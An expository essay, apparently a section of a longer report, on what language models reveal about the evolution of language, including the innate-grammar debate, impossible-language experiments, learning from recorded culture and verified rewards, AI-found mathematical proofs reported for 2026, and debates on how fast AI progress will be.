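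Berwick and Chomsky's theory can explain a delay before language but not the long delay between language and cities. Bolhuis and colleagues date the first *Homo sapiens* to about 200,000 years ago and the first clearly symbolic objects, such as shell beads, to about 100,000. They infer that language arose in between and set off rapid change, with cities and moon landings following in "a remarkably short space of time". But most of that time passed before any cities existed. The beads are also their main evidence for when language appeared, so the two appearing together in their account cannot count as further support. According to MIT News, Chomsky concedes that the empirical record is thin.

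Pinker and Bloom have less to explain because they never claimed that language should quickly lead to advanced technology. In their account, grammar was already useful to foragers, who needed to teach children, settle quarrels and plan hunts. They point out that the !Kung San of southern Africa know enough about wild plants and animals to astonish professional biologists. Their account explains why language evolved without farming or writing, but it doesn't explain the timing of those inventions.

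Boyd and colleagues' theory addresses the delay most directly. If each generation adds only a little, and small or isolated groups sometimes lose what they had, progress should be slow for a long time. Migliano and Vinicius emphasize social networks in *The origins of human cumulative culture* (2022), since foragers who moved between camps and cooperated with unrelated people could combine ideas from many groups. Climate may also have mattered. *Evolutionary Thinking in Microeconomic Models* summarizes the argument that the unstable climate of the last ice age favored people who were good at learning from others, while the steadier climate since then has favored accumulated knowledge.

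This theory's weakness is that population, social networks and climate could be combined to explain almost any timetable. But it does explain why people in the Middle East, China and the Americas independently began farming in the few thousand years after the ice age, although their ancestors had been apart for tens of thousands of years. A new mutation for language or intelligence could hardly have reached all of them in time, whereas the change in climate was worldwide.

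## What language models show about the evolution of language

Some researchers treat language models as evidence about how language evolved. One common argument is that models learn grammar without a built-in grammar, so people don't need one either. That would count against the view, held by Berwick and Chomsky and by Pinker and Bloom, that much of grammar is inborn. Another argument is that models get their general abilities from recorded culture, so language mattered in human evolution mainly because it transmitted culture, much as Boyd and colleagues suggest. Both arguments draw conclusions about people from evidence about models, which requires extra premises.

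### The case against a built-in grammar

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, makes the best-known case that grammar need not be inborn. He disputes Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus, that children hear too little to work out their language's grammar unless inborn constraints rule out most alternatives.

To turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A child who had heard only simpler sentences might conclude that the first "is" should move, which would give "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" Chomsky inferred that children must already expect rules to depend on how words group into phrases, not on word order. But ChatGPT formed the question correctly when Piantadosi asked, although nobody had built that expectation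 into it.

Piantadosi also cites a mathematical result by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi showing that, in principle, a learner that considers every possible computation can find the right grammar from correct sentences alone. Some linguists had claimed to prove that such learning was impossible.

Linguists disagree about how much of this to accept. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, partly supports Piantadosi on the poverty of the stimulus and on what Chomsky's followers mean by simplicity. Katzir, in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, rejects Piantadosi's claim that models are better theories of language than those of Chomsky's tradition. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) give the most detailed reply in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, challenging every step of the argument.

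Skeptics doubt that grammar tests show knowledge of grammar. In BLiMP, one such test, the verb comes right after its subject in two thirds of the sentences on subject-verb agreement. In the rest, such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", a program could succeed by making the verb agree with the first noun. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point to other evidence in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics of their 2025 article on linguistics and language models. Researchers have found representations of phrase structure inside models and changed the models' output by altering those representations. It now seems safe to say that large models, which can hold long and fluent conversations, have learned grammar.

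Kodner and colleagues argue more convincingly against the claim that models start without constraints. They cite an experiment that trained several kinds of network on a small set of examples that fitted both a word-order rule and a phrase-structure rule. Transformers learned the phrase-structure rule, while some older designs learned the word-order rule. The design of a network therefore favors some grammars over others, even if nobody intended it to. Kodner and colleagues add that Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner relies on calculations that no computer can carry out. Any learner with limited time and data has to favor some possibilities over others.

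A learner can do this in two ways, which are easiest to see in the formula

P(grammar | sentences) ∝ P(sentences | grammar) × P(grammar).

P(grammar) is how plausible the learner finds a grammar before hearing anything. A soft bias makes it small, while a hard constraint sets it to zero, and then no amount of evidence can raise it. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a grammar, and each relevant sentence is twice as probable if the grammar is right as if it is wrong. Ten such sentences multiply the odds in its favor by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which makes the grammar about as likely as not.

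Futrell and Mahowald think that models show how much soft biases can do, and that some of these biases may be inborn in people. Kodner and colleagues ask what such biases are "if not some form of the Universal Grammar", Chomsky's name for the inborn constraints on language. But if any inborn bias counts as Universal Grammar, nobody denies that Universal Grammar exists. For evolution, the important question is whether the bias is specific to language. The brain could have acquired a general tendency to look for certain patterns long before anyone spoke, whereas a bias useful only for grammar needs its own evolutionary explanation.

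Piantadosi is more cautious about this question than his title suggests. He writes that brain systems for predicting sequences might explain why languages have the form they do if language took over those older systems, but might not if language and the systems for processing it evolved together. He also notes that learners' weak biases can produce strong patterns once a language has passed through many generations, as in Simon Kirby's experiments with made-up names.

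### What children do with their input

Children might need built-in grammar even if models don't. Kodner and colleagues stress that children hear far less language than a large model is trained on, yet mostly follow the grammar of their language by the age of three. Piantadosi agrees that it will be important to see how models do with as much data as a person gets. Models trained on about as much language as a child hears learn much of English grammar but still fall short of people.

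Children also make different mistakes from neural networks. They often say "feeled" for "felt", and in the studies that Kodner and colleagues cite, such errors make up 5 to 10% of what children produce. Opposite errors, such as "wang" for "winged", are far rarer, at about 0.2% in English. Neural networks trained to form past tenses have repeatedly failed to reproduce this difference, even when they get most verbs right. Kodner and colleagues compare drawing conclusions about people from models to concluding that birds burn jet fuel because planes do. The past-tense evidence comes from specialized networks built before 2024, so it may not hold for large language models, but it illustrates that two learners can arrive at the same grammar in different ways.

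A model that learned exactly as much as a child from exactly the same input would show that a child could learn language without an inborn grammar. Children might still have one if it makes learning faster. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* tested a similar idea by training a model with a billion weights first on wordless sequences that followed grammatical operations, including Merge, and then on web text. Each of the 500 steps on wordless sequences saved about 15 steps on text, so the model needed 29% fewer steps in total to match one trained for 25,000 steps on text alone.

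A head start with grammar therefore helps, at least for a network. However, training first on brackets that may cross saved just as much, although such brackets resemble human grammar far less. The model trained first on grammar also did no better on BLiMP than the model with no head start. The experiment makes it plausible that evolution could favor an inborn bias, but it gives no reason to think the bias must resemble the one Chomsky proposed.

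An important part of Piantadosi's argument still holds. Language models learn grammar from examples without having its principles built in, which refutes the claim that no learner can. Their success does not show how much of grammar children learn.

### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

Chomsky and his colleagues have a different reply to Piantadosi. They say models can learn "impossible" languages, which no child could acquire, just as easily as real ones. If so, a model's success with English would not help explain why human languages are the way they are.

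Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this claim by altering the English text of the BabyLM collection according to various rules. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, five times with different random starts. For simplicity, the examples in the table move whole words, but the researchers moved tokens.

| Rule | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes |
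|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | very his bookshelf He messy cleans (or any other order) |
| One scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | messy He bookshelf his cleans very (for example) |
| A fixed reordering within each group of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy |
| Every other word first, then the rest | He his messy cleans very bookshelf |
| Complete reversal | bookshelf messy very his cleans He |
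| A singular or plural marker four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

Language models found English easier to predict than every shuffled version of it. Random shuffling was the hardest to predict, followed by shuffling according to sentence length, then shuffling within small groups of words. Reversed English was much closer to normal English in difficulty. Versions with a late marker were only slightly harder than one with the marker right after the verb.

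Because those last differences were so small, Kallini and colleagues measured each marker's surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. Models gave the marker the highest probability when it came right after the verb. They also learned to predict it four tokens or four words later, though less well. The researchers also copied a model's internal activity on a sentence with a plural subject into its processing of one with a singular subject. This showed that all the models carried information about the subject's number to the marker in a similar way, but the models trained on the natural rule learned to do so sooner.

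Kallini and colleagues attribute the preference for English to information locality. Words that help predict each other, such as "messy" and "bookshelf", tend to be close together in real languages, and models that predict one word after another benefit from this. People also process speech as it arrives, so the same pressure could have shaped human languages. The bias toward local information would then fit language without being specific to it.

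But some of the impossible languages would be hard for any learner. A sentence of seven different words has 7! = 5,040 possible orders, so shuffling it at random adds log₂ 5,040, or about 12.3, unpredictable bits. In their commentary *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Bowers and Mitchell object that the languages that models found difficult are just more complex or random. They consider the models' success with other impossible languages more revealing, and think it disqualifies models as accounts of how people learn. The results for reversed English and late markers give this argument from success some support, since these are orderly rules that supposedly no human language follows, and the models learned them fairly well.

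Later experiments have not found a clear boundary between possible and impossible languages. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) used translations of the same sentences into 12 languages to keep content constant. GPT-2 almost always learned a real language more easily than its own shuffled versions. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighboring tokens made no significant difference. However, across languages, GPT-2 learned Russian, Turkish and Arabic less easily than English shuffled in groups of three tokens. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) goes further, reporting that GPT-2 often does better on the impossible version of a language. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), English with a negation rule that depends on whether a number is odd or even was about as easy to learn as normal English, while reversed sentences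 were harder.

Yang and colleagues also tested conceivable word orders that no known language uses, such as "red three those houses". GPT-2 predicted these no worse than the orders that real languages use, but it generalized better from the real orders, so whether its results match a human preference depends on the test.

The difference seems to affect larger models less. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes on altered versions of about 10 million words of English. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on its normal counterpart.

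| Altered language | GPT-2, 0.1 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 84% | 34% | 39% |
| Scrambled by length | 58% | 22% | 17% |
| Every other token first | 30% | 13% | 10% |
| Partly reversed | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Marker four words late | 33% | 2% | 1% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. But most of the drop occurs between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, which has only about four times as many weights. The Qwen models had already trained on 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text, so they could treat an altered language as encoded English, much as an English speaker learns pig Latin. A child learning a first language can't do this. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which languages a large model could learn from scratch.

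What people can learn is also unclear. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Those participants already spoke another language, so they too had a head start. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) points to evidence that the brain's language areas become less active when people process impossible structures, but notes that there is still no solid theory of what human grammar rules out. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a model favors the same structures as people do.

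Chomsky's claim that language models can't distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones at all is too strong, at least for small models, but their preference for possible languages is weak and uneven. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), by Kallini and Potts, proposes the more useful approach of changing the design of models to see which changes make them better at distinguishing the two. If a general limit, such as a poor memory for distant words, produced human-like preferences, there would be less reason to think that evolution had to supply a separate faculty for grammar.

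### From recorded culture to human evolution

The argument about culture assumes that models get their general abilities mainly from cultural content, and that people got theirs in a similar way. Experiments on training data only partly support the first assumption. Even if it is true, the comparison with people has several gaps.

*Cognition Without Consciousness*, a preprint, suggests that human intelligence may have emerged as a growing base of symbolic knowledge evolved together with brains that could operate on it, rather than through dramatic genetic changes alone. It identifies this knowledge base with language itself, which it says contains "patterns of thought" as well as information. The proposal therefore doesn't choose between language as a way to pass on culture and language as an aid to thinking.

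Models also learn from a culture that people built over thousands of years. The first people to speak had no textbooks to inherit and probably few techniques. Language is less useful for passing on culture when there is little culture to pass on, so the benefits a model gets from the web can't explain why language first evolved. The everyday uses that Pinker and Bloom emphasize, such as planning hunts, would have been valuable from the start.

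Models also learn from writing, which is only about 5,000 years old, so nearly all of the evolution of language happened without it. *The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition*, by Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty, reports that only 4,178 of 7,168 living languages use a writing system, and that most populations became widely literate only in the last century. Writing can preserve a proof unchanged for centuries, without people having to remember and repeat it as they would a spoken explanation. Models may therefore show how much a learner can gain from an archive, which is more than early humans could have gained from speech alone.

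Language models may also make language look more important than it was to early humans. A kayak maker's apprentice can listen, watch, copy and handle the materials, but a model trained only on text has to learn about kayaks from language alone. Its success therefore doesn't show how much early humans learned from speech and how much from watching. The experiment in which people learned to make stone flakes is better evidence on this question, because it compared speech with other ways of teaching.

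Language models can't show what change allowed our ancestors to absorb so much culture, because the models start with a powerful way of learning already in place. Engineers designed the transformer, chose prediction as its task and kept the designs that learned best from text. Evolution could not select brains for learning from libraries, because libraries did not exist yet. Our ancestors needed more than access to culture, since a chimpanzee that grows up among people doesn't learn to do algebra. The change might have been a faculty for language, a better general memory, or a stronger tendency to copy others.

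Learning from culture is different from creating it. For culture to accumulate, some people have to improve on what they were taught, and others have to adopt the improvements. Pretraining resembles only learning what is already known. Models have since proved new theorems, so they can also add to culture, but they began with most of recorded mathematics. Their discoveries don't show how people who started with almost nothing could begin to accumulate culture.

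### Balloons, sharks and dolphins

Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty conclude that language models by themselves reveal very little about how people learn language or how it evolved. They compare using models for this purpose to studying a hot-air balloon to learn how animals fly. They divide the study of any evolved trait into its evolutionary history, its function, its development in an individual and its mechanism. Models differ from people in history, development and mechanism. Models share only part of the function, because they imitate writing, while people also take turns, gesture and correct misunderstandings.

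The comparison is a good one, but it allows for more than they suggest. A balloon refutes the claim that nothing can fly without wings, and a model can likewise refute a claim about what any learner must have, such as the claim that nothing can learn grammar without inborn grammatical principles. But a balloon can't show how birds came to fly. The argument about culture relies on models to show that kind of history, so the objection weakens it more than it weakens Piantadosi's argument.

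Futrell and Mahowald defend comparisons between very different systems. Their example is sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which listen for echoes. They argue that dolphin scientists could learn a lot by studying sharks, because it would force them to ask what catching prey requires. This is a reasonable defense of using models to generate hypotheses, but researchers still have to test those hypotheses on people.

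Futrell and Mahowald also accept an objection from researchers who study how languages evolve. A language passed from learner to learner can become very predictable but useless if the learners don't need to communicate with it. In Kirby's experiment, for example, "tuge" became the word for everything that moved sideways. Ordinary pretraining doesn't require a model to communicate, only to predict what people have written.

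### What each account would have to revise

Defenders of an inborn language faculty would have to give up the claim that grammar cannot, even in principle, be learned without it. They can still argue that children get too little input to learn grammar without such a faculty. That argument would also be hard to defend if models trained on input like a child's matched three-year-olds and made the same mistakes. The best remaining evidence for the faculty would then have to come from genes, brains and children.

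Berwick and Chomsky would also have to explain how models can reason without anyone building Merge into them. They might answer that training produced something equivalent. Futrell and Mahowald say it would be a striking victory for Chomsky's tradition if models had learned the structures that linguists proposed. But that result would also mean that the structures can be learned, which would weaken the case for a special mutation.

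Boyd and colleagues would have less to revise, because they already hold that genes and culture evolved together and that language is one way of learning among several. If grammar is learnable, more of it can be part of culture, which fits their account. A model that gained broad abilities from a language with hardly any cultural content would challenge that account, because it would suggest that language aids thinking and could have been valuable before there was much culture to pass on.

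Both kinds of account can fit most of the evidence because they are about what happened to our ancestors, while models show what some learners can do. A person who could learn grammar without an inborn faculty may still have one, and an ability that now depends on culture may have begun for another reason. A more direct test would use a population of artificial learners that started without a language, had to cooperate, and passed on what they worked out. Researchers could give some populations a built-in grammar and others a better memory, then compare how quickly useful techniques accumulated.

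## Going beyond the written record, and the pace of AI progress

Mathematics is a good test of whether abilities learned from human text extend beyond what that text contains, because a computer can check a proof that nobody has written before. In 2026, AI systems produced many such proofs.

### Two results that were not in the record

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A formula combines true-or-false variables in groups of three, such as

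(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d),

and the task is to find out whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Here, making a and c true works. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. In their hypothesis, there is some fixed c > 0 such that every algorithm needs 2^(cn) steps.

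OpenAI's AI refuted this in October 2026. Its algorithm takes about

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. The gain is purely theoretical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm still tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

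People contributed little to a second refutation. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Claude could not have copied the answer from the written record. If anything, the record favored the hypothesis, since researchers had derived many results by assuming it was true.

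The Riemann hypothesis is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

extended to complex numbers. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, ζ(s) equals zero only where the real part of s is exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than √x · ln x. For x equal to a trillion, that means an error below 28 million in a count of about 37.6 billion. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie less than 1/2 from the line. AI had already reduced the distance to at most 3/8, as Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found, which reduces it to zero.

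The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Several independent programs checked it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. A written version would be about 60,000 pages long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's original figure of 250,000 was a joke.

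Alpöge contributed far more to the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis than anyone did to Claude's 3-SAT algorithm. In his account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he had the two of them try to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right counterpart in number theory. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied dozens of surprising steps. Marcus's *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) says that the work took months and that current AI could not have done it alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike most recent ones, seemed to need an expert guide.

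An expert guide is not always necessary, though this proof may have needed one. Anthropic describes how Claude found an earlier, partial result about the zeta function. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told it to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found the result.

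Models still fail at most open problems. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 of them, less than 10% of the problems it had given its AI, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

### Learning from checked answers

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a person wrote. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers rewards it for being right, so it can reinforce a solution that no person has written. A program checks each attempt, for example by running code or comparing a number with the known answer. In a method that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the model makes G attempts at a problem, with rewards r₁ to r_G, each 1 or 0. Leaving out a scaling factor, attempt i then gets the score

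Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G.

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and the tokens in the failed attempts less probable. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

So the model has to succeed occasionally before practice can help. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

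1 − (1 − p)^G,

which is only 0.8% for p = 0.1% and eight attempts. Pretraining on human text is the usual way to get a model that succeeds often enough to start learning.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removed human-written problems from this stage. One model invented small programming tasks and solved them, while a Python interpreter checked the answers. Some tasks asked for a program's output, some for an input that would produce a given output, and some for the program itself. For inventing a task, the model received a reward equal to the share of its attempts that failed, or nothing if they all failed, which encouraged difficult but solvable tasks. On a combined average of mathematics and programming tests, the model did better than similar models that had practiced on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. However, it started from Qwen2.5, which had already trained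 on trillions of tokens, so it is not an example of general ability without human text.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI will soon learn mostly from the results of its own actions. They cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through practice. They also warn that a model that imitates people can inherit their mistakes. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might attribute a physical event to spirits, and only contact with the world could correct it.

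Silver had already helped show that practice can completely replace the human record in a narrow field. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person without seeing any human games. But its developers gave it the rules, and learning chess did not teach it about other subjects, such as chemistry.

### Whether practice adds abilities or brings them out

Yue and colleagues (2025) doubt that reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts, often a hundred or more. This happened in mathematics, programming and reasoning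 about images.

An invented example with two problems shows how this is possible.

| | Problem 1, one attempt | Problem 2, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more reliable but can no longer solve the second problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. But they found that models can gain new solutions by learning from a stronger model's written solutions.

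One reply is that an original model's rare successes may be lucky guesses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By that standard, a trained model stayed ahead of the original on competition mathematics even with many attempts. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate its judgments were.

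Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on varied tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original never solved in any number of attempts. On several mathematics tests, though, the researchers saw the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful experiment for choosing between the explanations, because the researchers controlled what the model had learned. They taught it invented operations on strings of letters, gave the operations meaningless names, and then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two operations in sequence. The model learned to combine operations in pairs it had not practiced, and then in longer chains. Ordinary training on the same problems did not produce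 this ability. Practice can therefore teach a model to combine methods, at least when it has already learned each one separately.

The distinction between adding an ability and bringing it out also matters less for long tasks. If a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Raising its reliability to 99% per step gives it a 37% chance. The original model could "already" produce the proof only in the sense that random typing could. Yue and colleagues tested much shorter solutions, where a few hundred attempts can reasonably make up for a lack of skill.

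### Which versions of the content explanation survive

The results of 2026 refute the claim, made by some defenders of the cultural-technology view, that models can only transmit what people have recorded. They also show that, at least in mathematics, a model's abilities can go beyond its training text.

The new proofs are still consistent with the claim that the abilities come from recorded facts and methods. Alpöge describes his proof as a descendant of an earlier argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and says it contains "an astounding amount of mathematics". Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude's 3-SAT paper lists 92 references, on subjects as distant as random variables and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician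 Tim Gowers as saying that an OpenAI model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" when it disproved a conjecture in geometry, although he credits no person with the solution. The checking also relies on culture, because the Riemann proof builds on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that people had formalized.

This evidence shows that the models used recorded methods, but not that those methods are the main source of their ability. Defenders of the form explanation can reply that every mathematician has access to the same number theory, and that reasoning in language let the models combine its methods. Vintage models might help separate the two explanations. Levine and colleagues tested whether Talkie could learn Python, a notation that was new to it. A harder test would let it practice with a proof checker and see which theorems proved since 1930 it could find.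 Success would show that those theorems can be found without the later record, though the model would still have the mathematics of 1930.

Fortnow thinks some problems will need more than recombination. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he predicts that he will not live to see a proof about P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. He writes that setting language models to work on it is like sending many cavemen to the moon, because too much has to come first. A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, and that people also once had no idea how to rule out every possible way of stacking spheres. The objection seems fair, since Fortnow admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he did not imagine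 AI would be finding proofs within five years.

### Content or architecture

The same distinction came up in a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, where the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether one AI project could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely because he believed an intelligent system depends mostly on content, the huge number of facts and methods that many people gather slowly. In *I Heart CYC*, he praised Cyc, a project that had spent decades entering common sense into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky put more weight on architecture, the design that lets a system learn and reason. He thought a good enough design could find its own content and then improve itself.

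Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about language models. The models need an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected, but a fairly simple design absorbs it without anyone entering it by hand. After AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games in 2017, Yudkowsky cited it as evidence that architecture matters more than content. Hanson replied that success at one narrow game shows little about systems that need many different skills. Language models trained on problems with checked answers have both a large store of content and a way to go beyond it, so their success doesn't clearly support either man's view.

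The two sides also draw different lessons from comparing humans with chimpanzees. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and took only a few million years to evolve from those of a common ancestor, yet humans have reached the moon. He infers that modest improvements in a mind can produce enormous gains, and that AI might make a similar jump.

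The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagrees in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology, or passing on culture, so they were much worse at these things than they would have been with slightly different brains. When selection began to favor such abilities, they improved quickly. But AI developers always try to make their systems more useful, so they should make easy improvements as they go. Christiano therefore expects fast but fairly continuous progress, with no sudden jump from useless to superhuman.

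Quintin Pope gives culture a larger role in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that much of the gap between people and chimpanzees came from crossing a one-time threshold, after which people could pass on enough of what they had learned for knowledge to accumulate. In his view, AI systems have already had the corresponding benefit, because pretraining gives them what earlier generations learned.

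If that is right, progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 may be a poor guide to the future. On this view, models approached human abilities quickly because people had already done the work and written it down, and the gain from learning that material can't be repeated. Herrmann's finding that toddlers and chimpanzees do equally well on physical tasks fits this reading of human history. But the argument limits only one source of progress, and an AI system that makes discoveries can add to the written record.

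### When human text runs out

Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers will have used all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. That is 20 times as much as Llama 3 trained on. A formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough idea of what the rest is worth. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens, it predicts an average error of

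1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28.

Increasing the training data from 15 to 300 trillion tokens lowers the formula's last term from 0.08 to 0.04, which reduces perplexity by about 5%. The formula comes from much smaller models, and a small overall improvement in prediction can include a large improvement in some rare skill. Still, training on the remaining text would probably bring much less progress than training on the first 15 trillion tokens did.

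What happens after that depends on where general abilities come from.

| Source of general abilities | What should drive further progress | Where progress should be slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded content that models only transmit | New writing by people | Everywhere |
| Recorded content that models combine and extend | Practice and experiments | Subjects with few recorded methods or no quick way to check answers |
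| Language as a medium for reasoning | Longer and better reasoning | Subjects that are hard to describe in words |
| Sequence structure | Richer artificial data | Subjects that depend on facts about the world |

The mathematical results rule out the first row. They fit the second and third about equally well, because mathematics has many recorded methods, can be put into words and is easy to check. They also give little reason to expect a general slowdown when text runs out. One of the results, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came much earlier than forecasters expected. According to Mowshowitz, the forecasting site Metaculus put it in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and around 2035 just before the announcement.

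Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, now argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything it can definitely test, including building better AI. The first part is plausible, though it matters how hard the testing is. Lean can reject a faulty proof without anyone running an experiment. A doctor may have to wait years to learn whether a treatment prolonged a life, and a historian may never find the document that would settle a question. AI research is somewhere in between. A program can score a small model automatically, but finding out whether a new design works at full size may require an expensive training run, and test scores do not always show whether a model is safe or useful.
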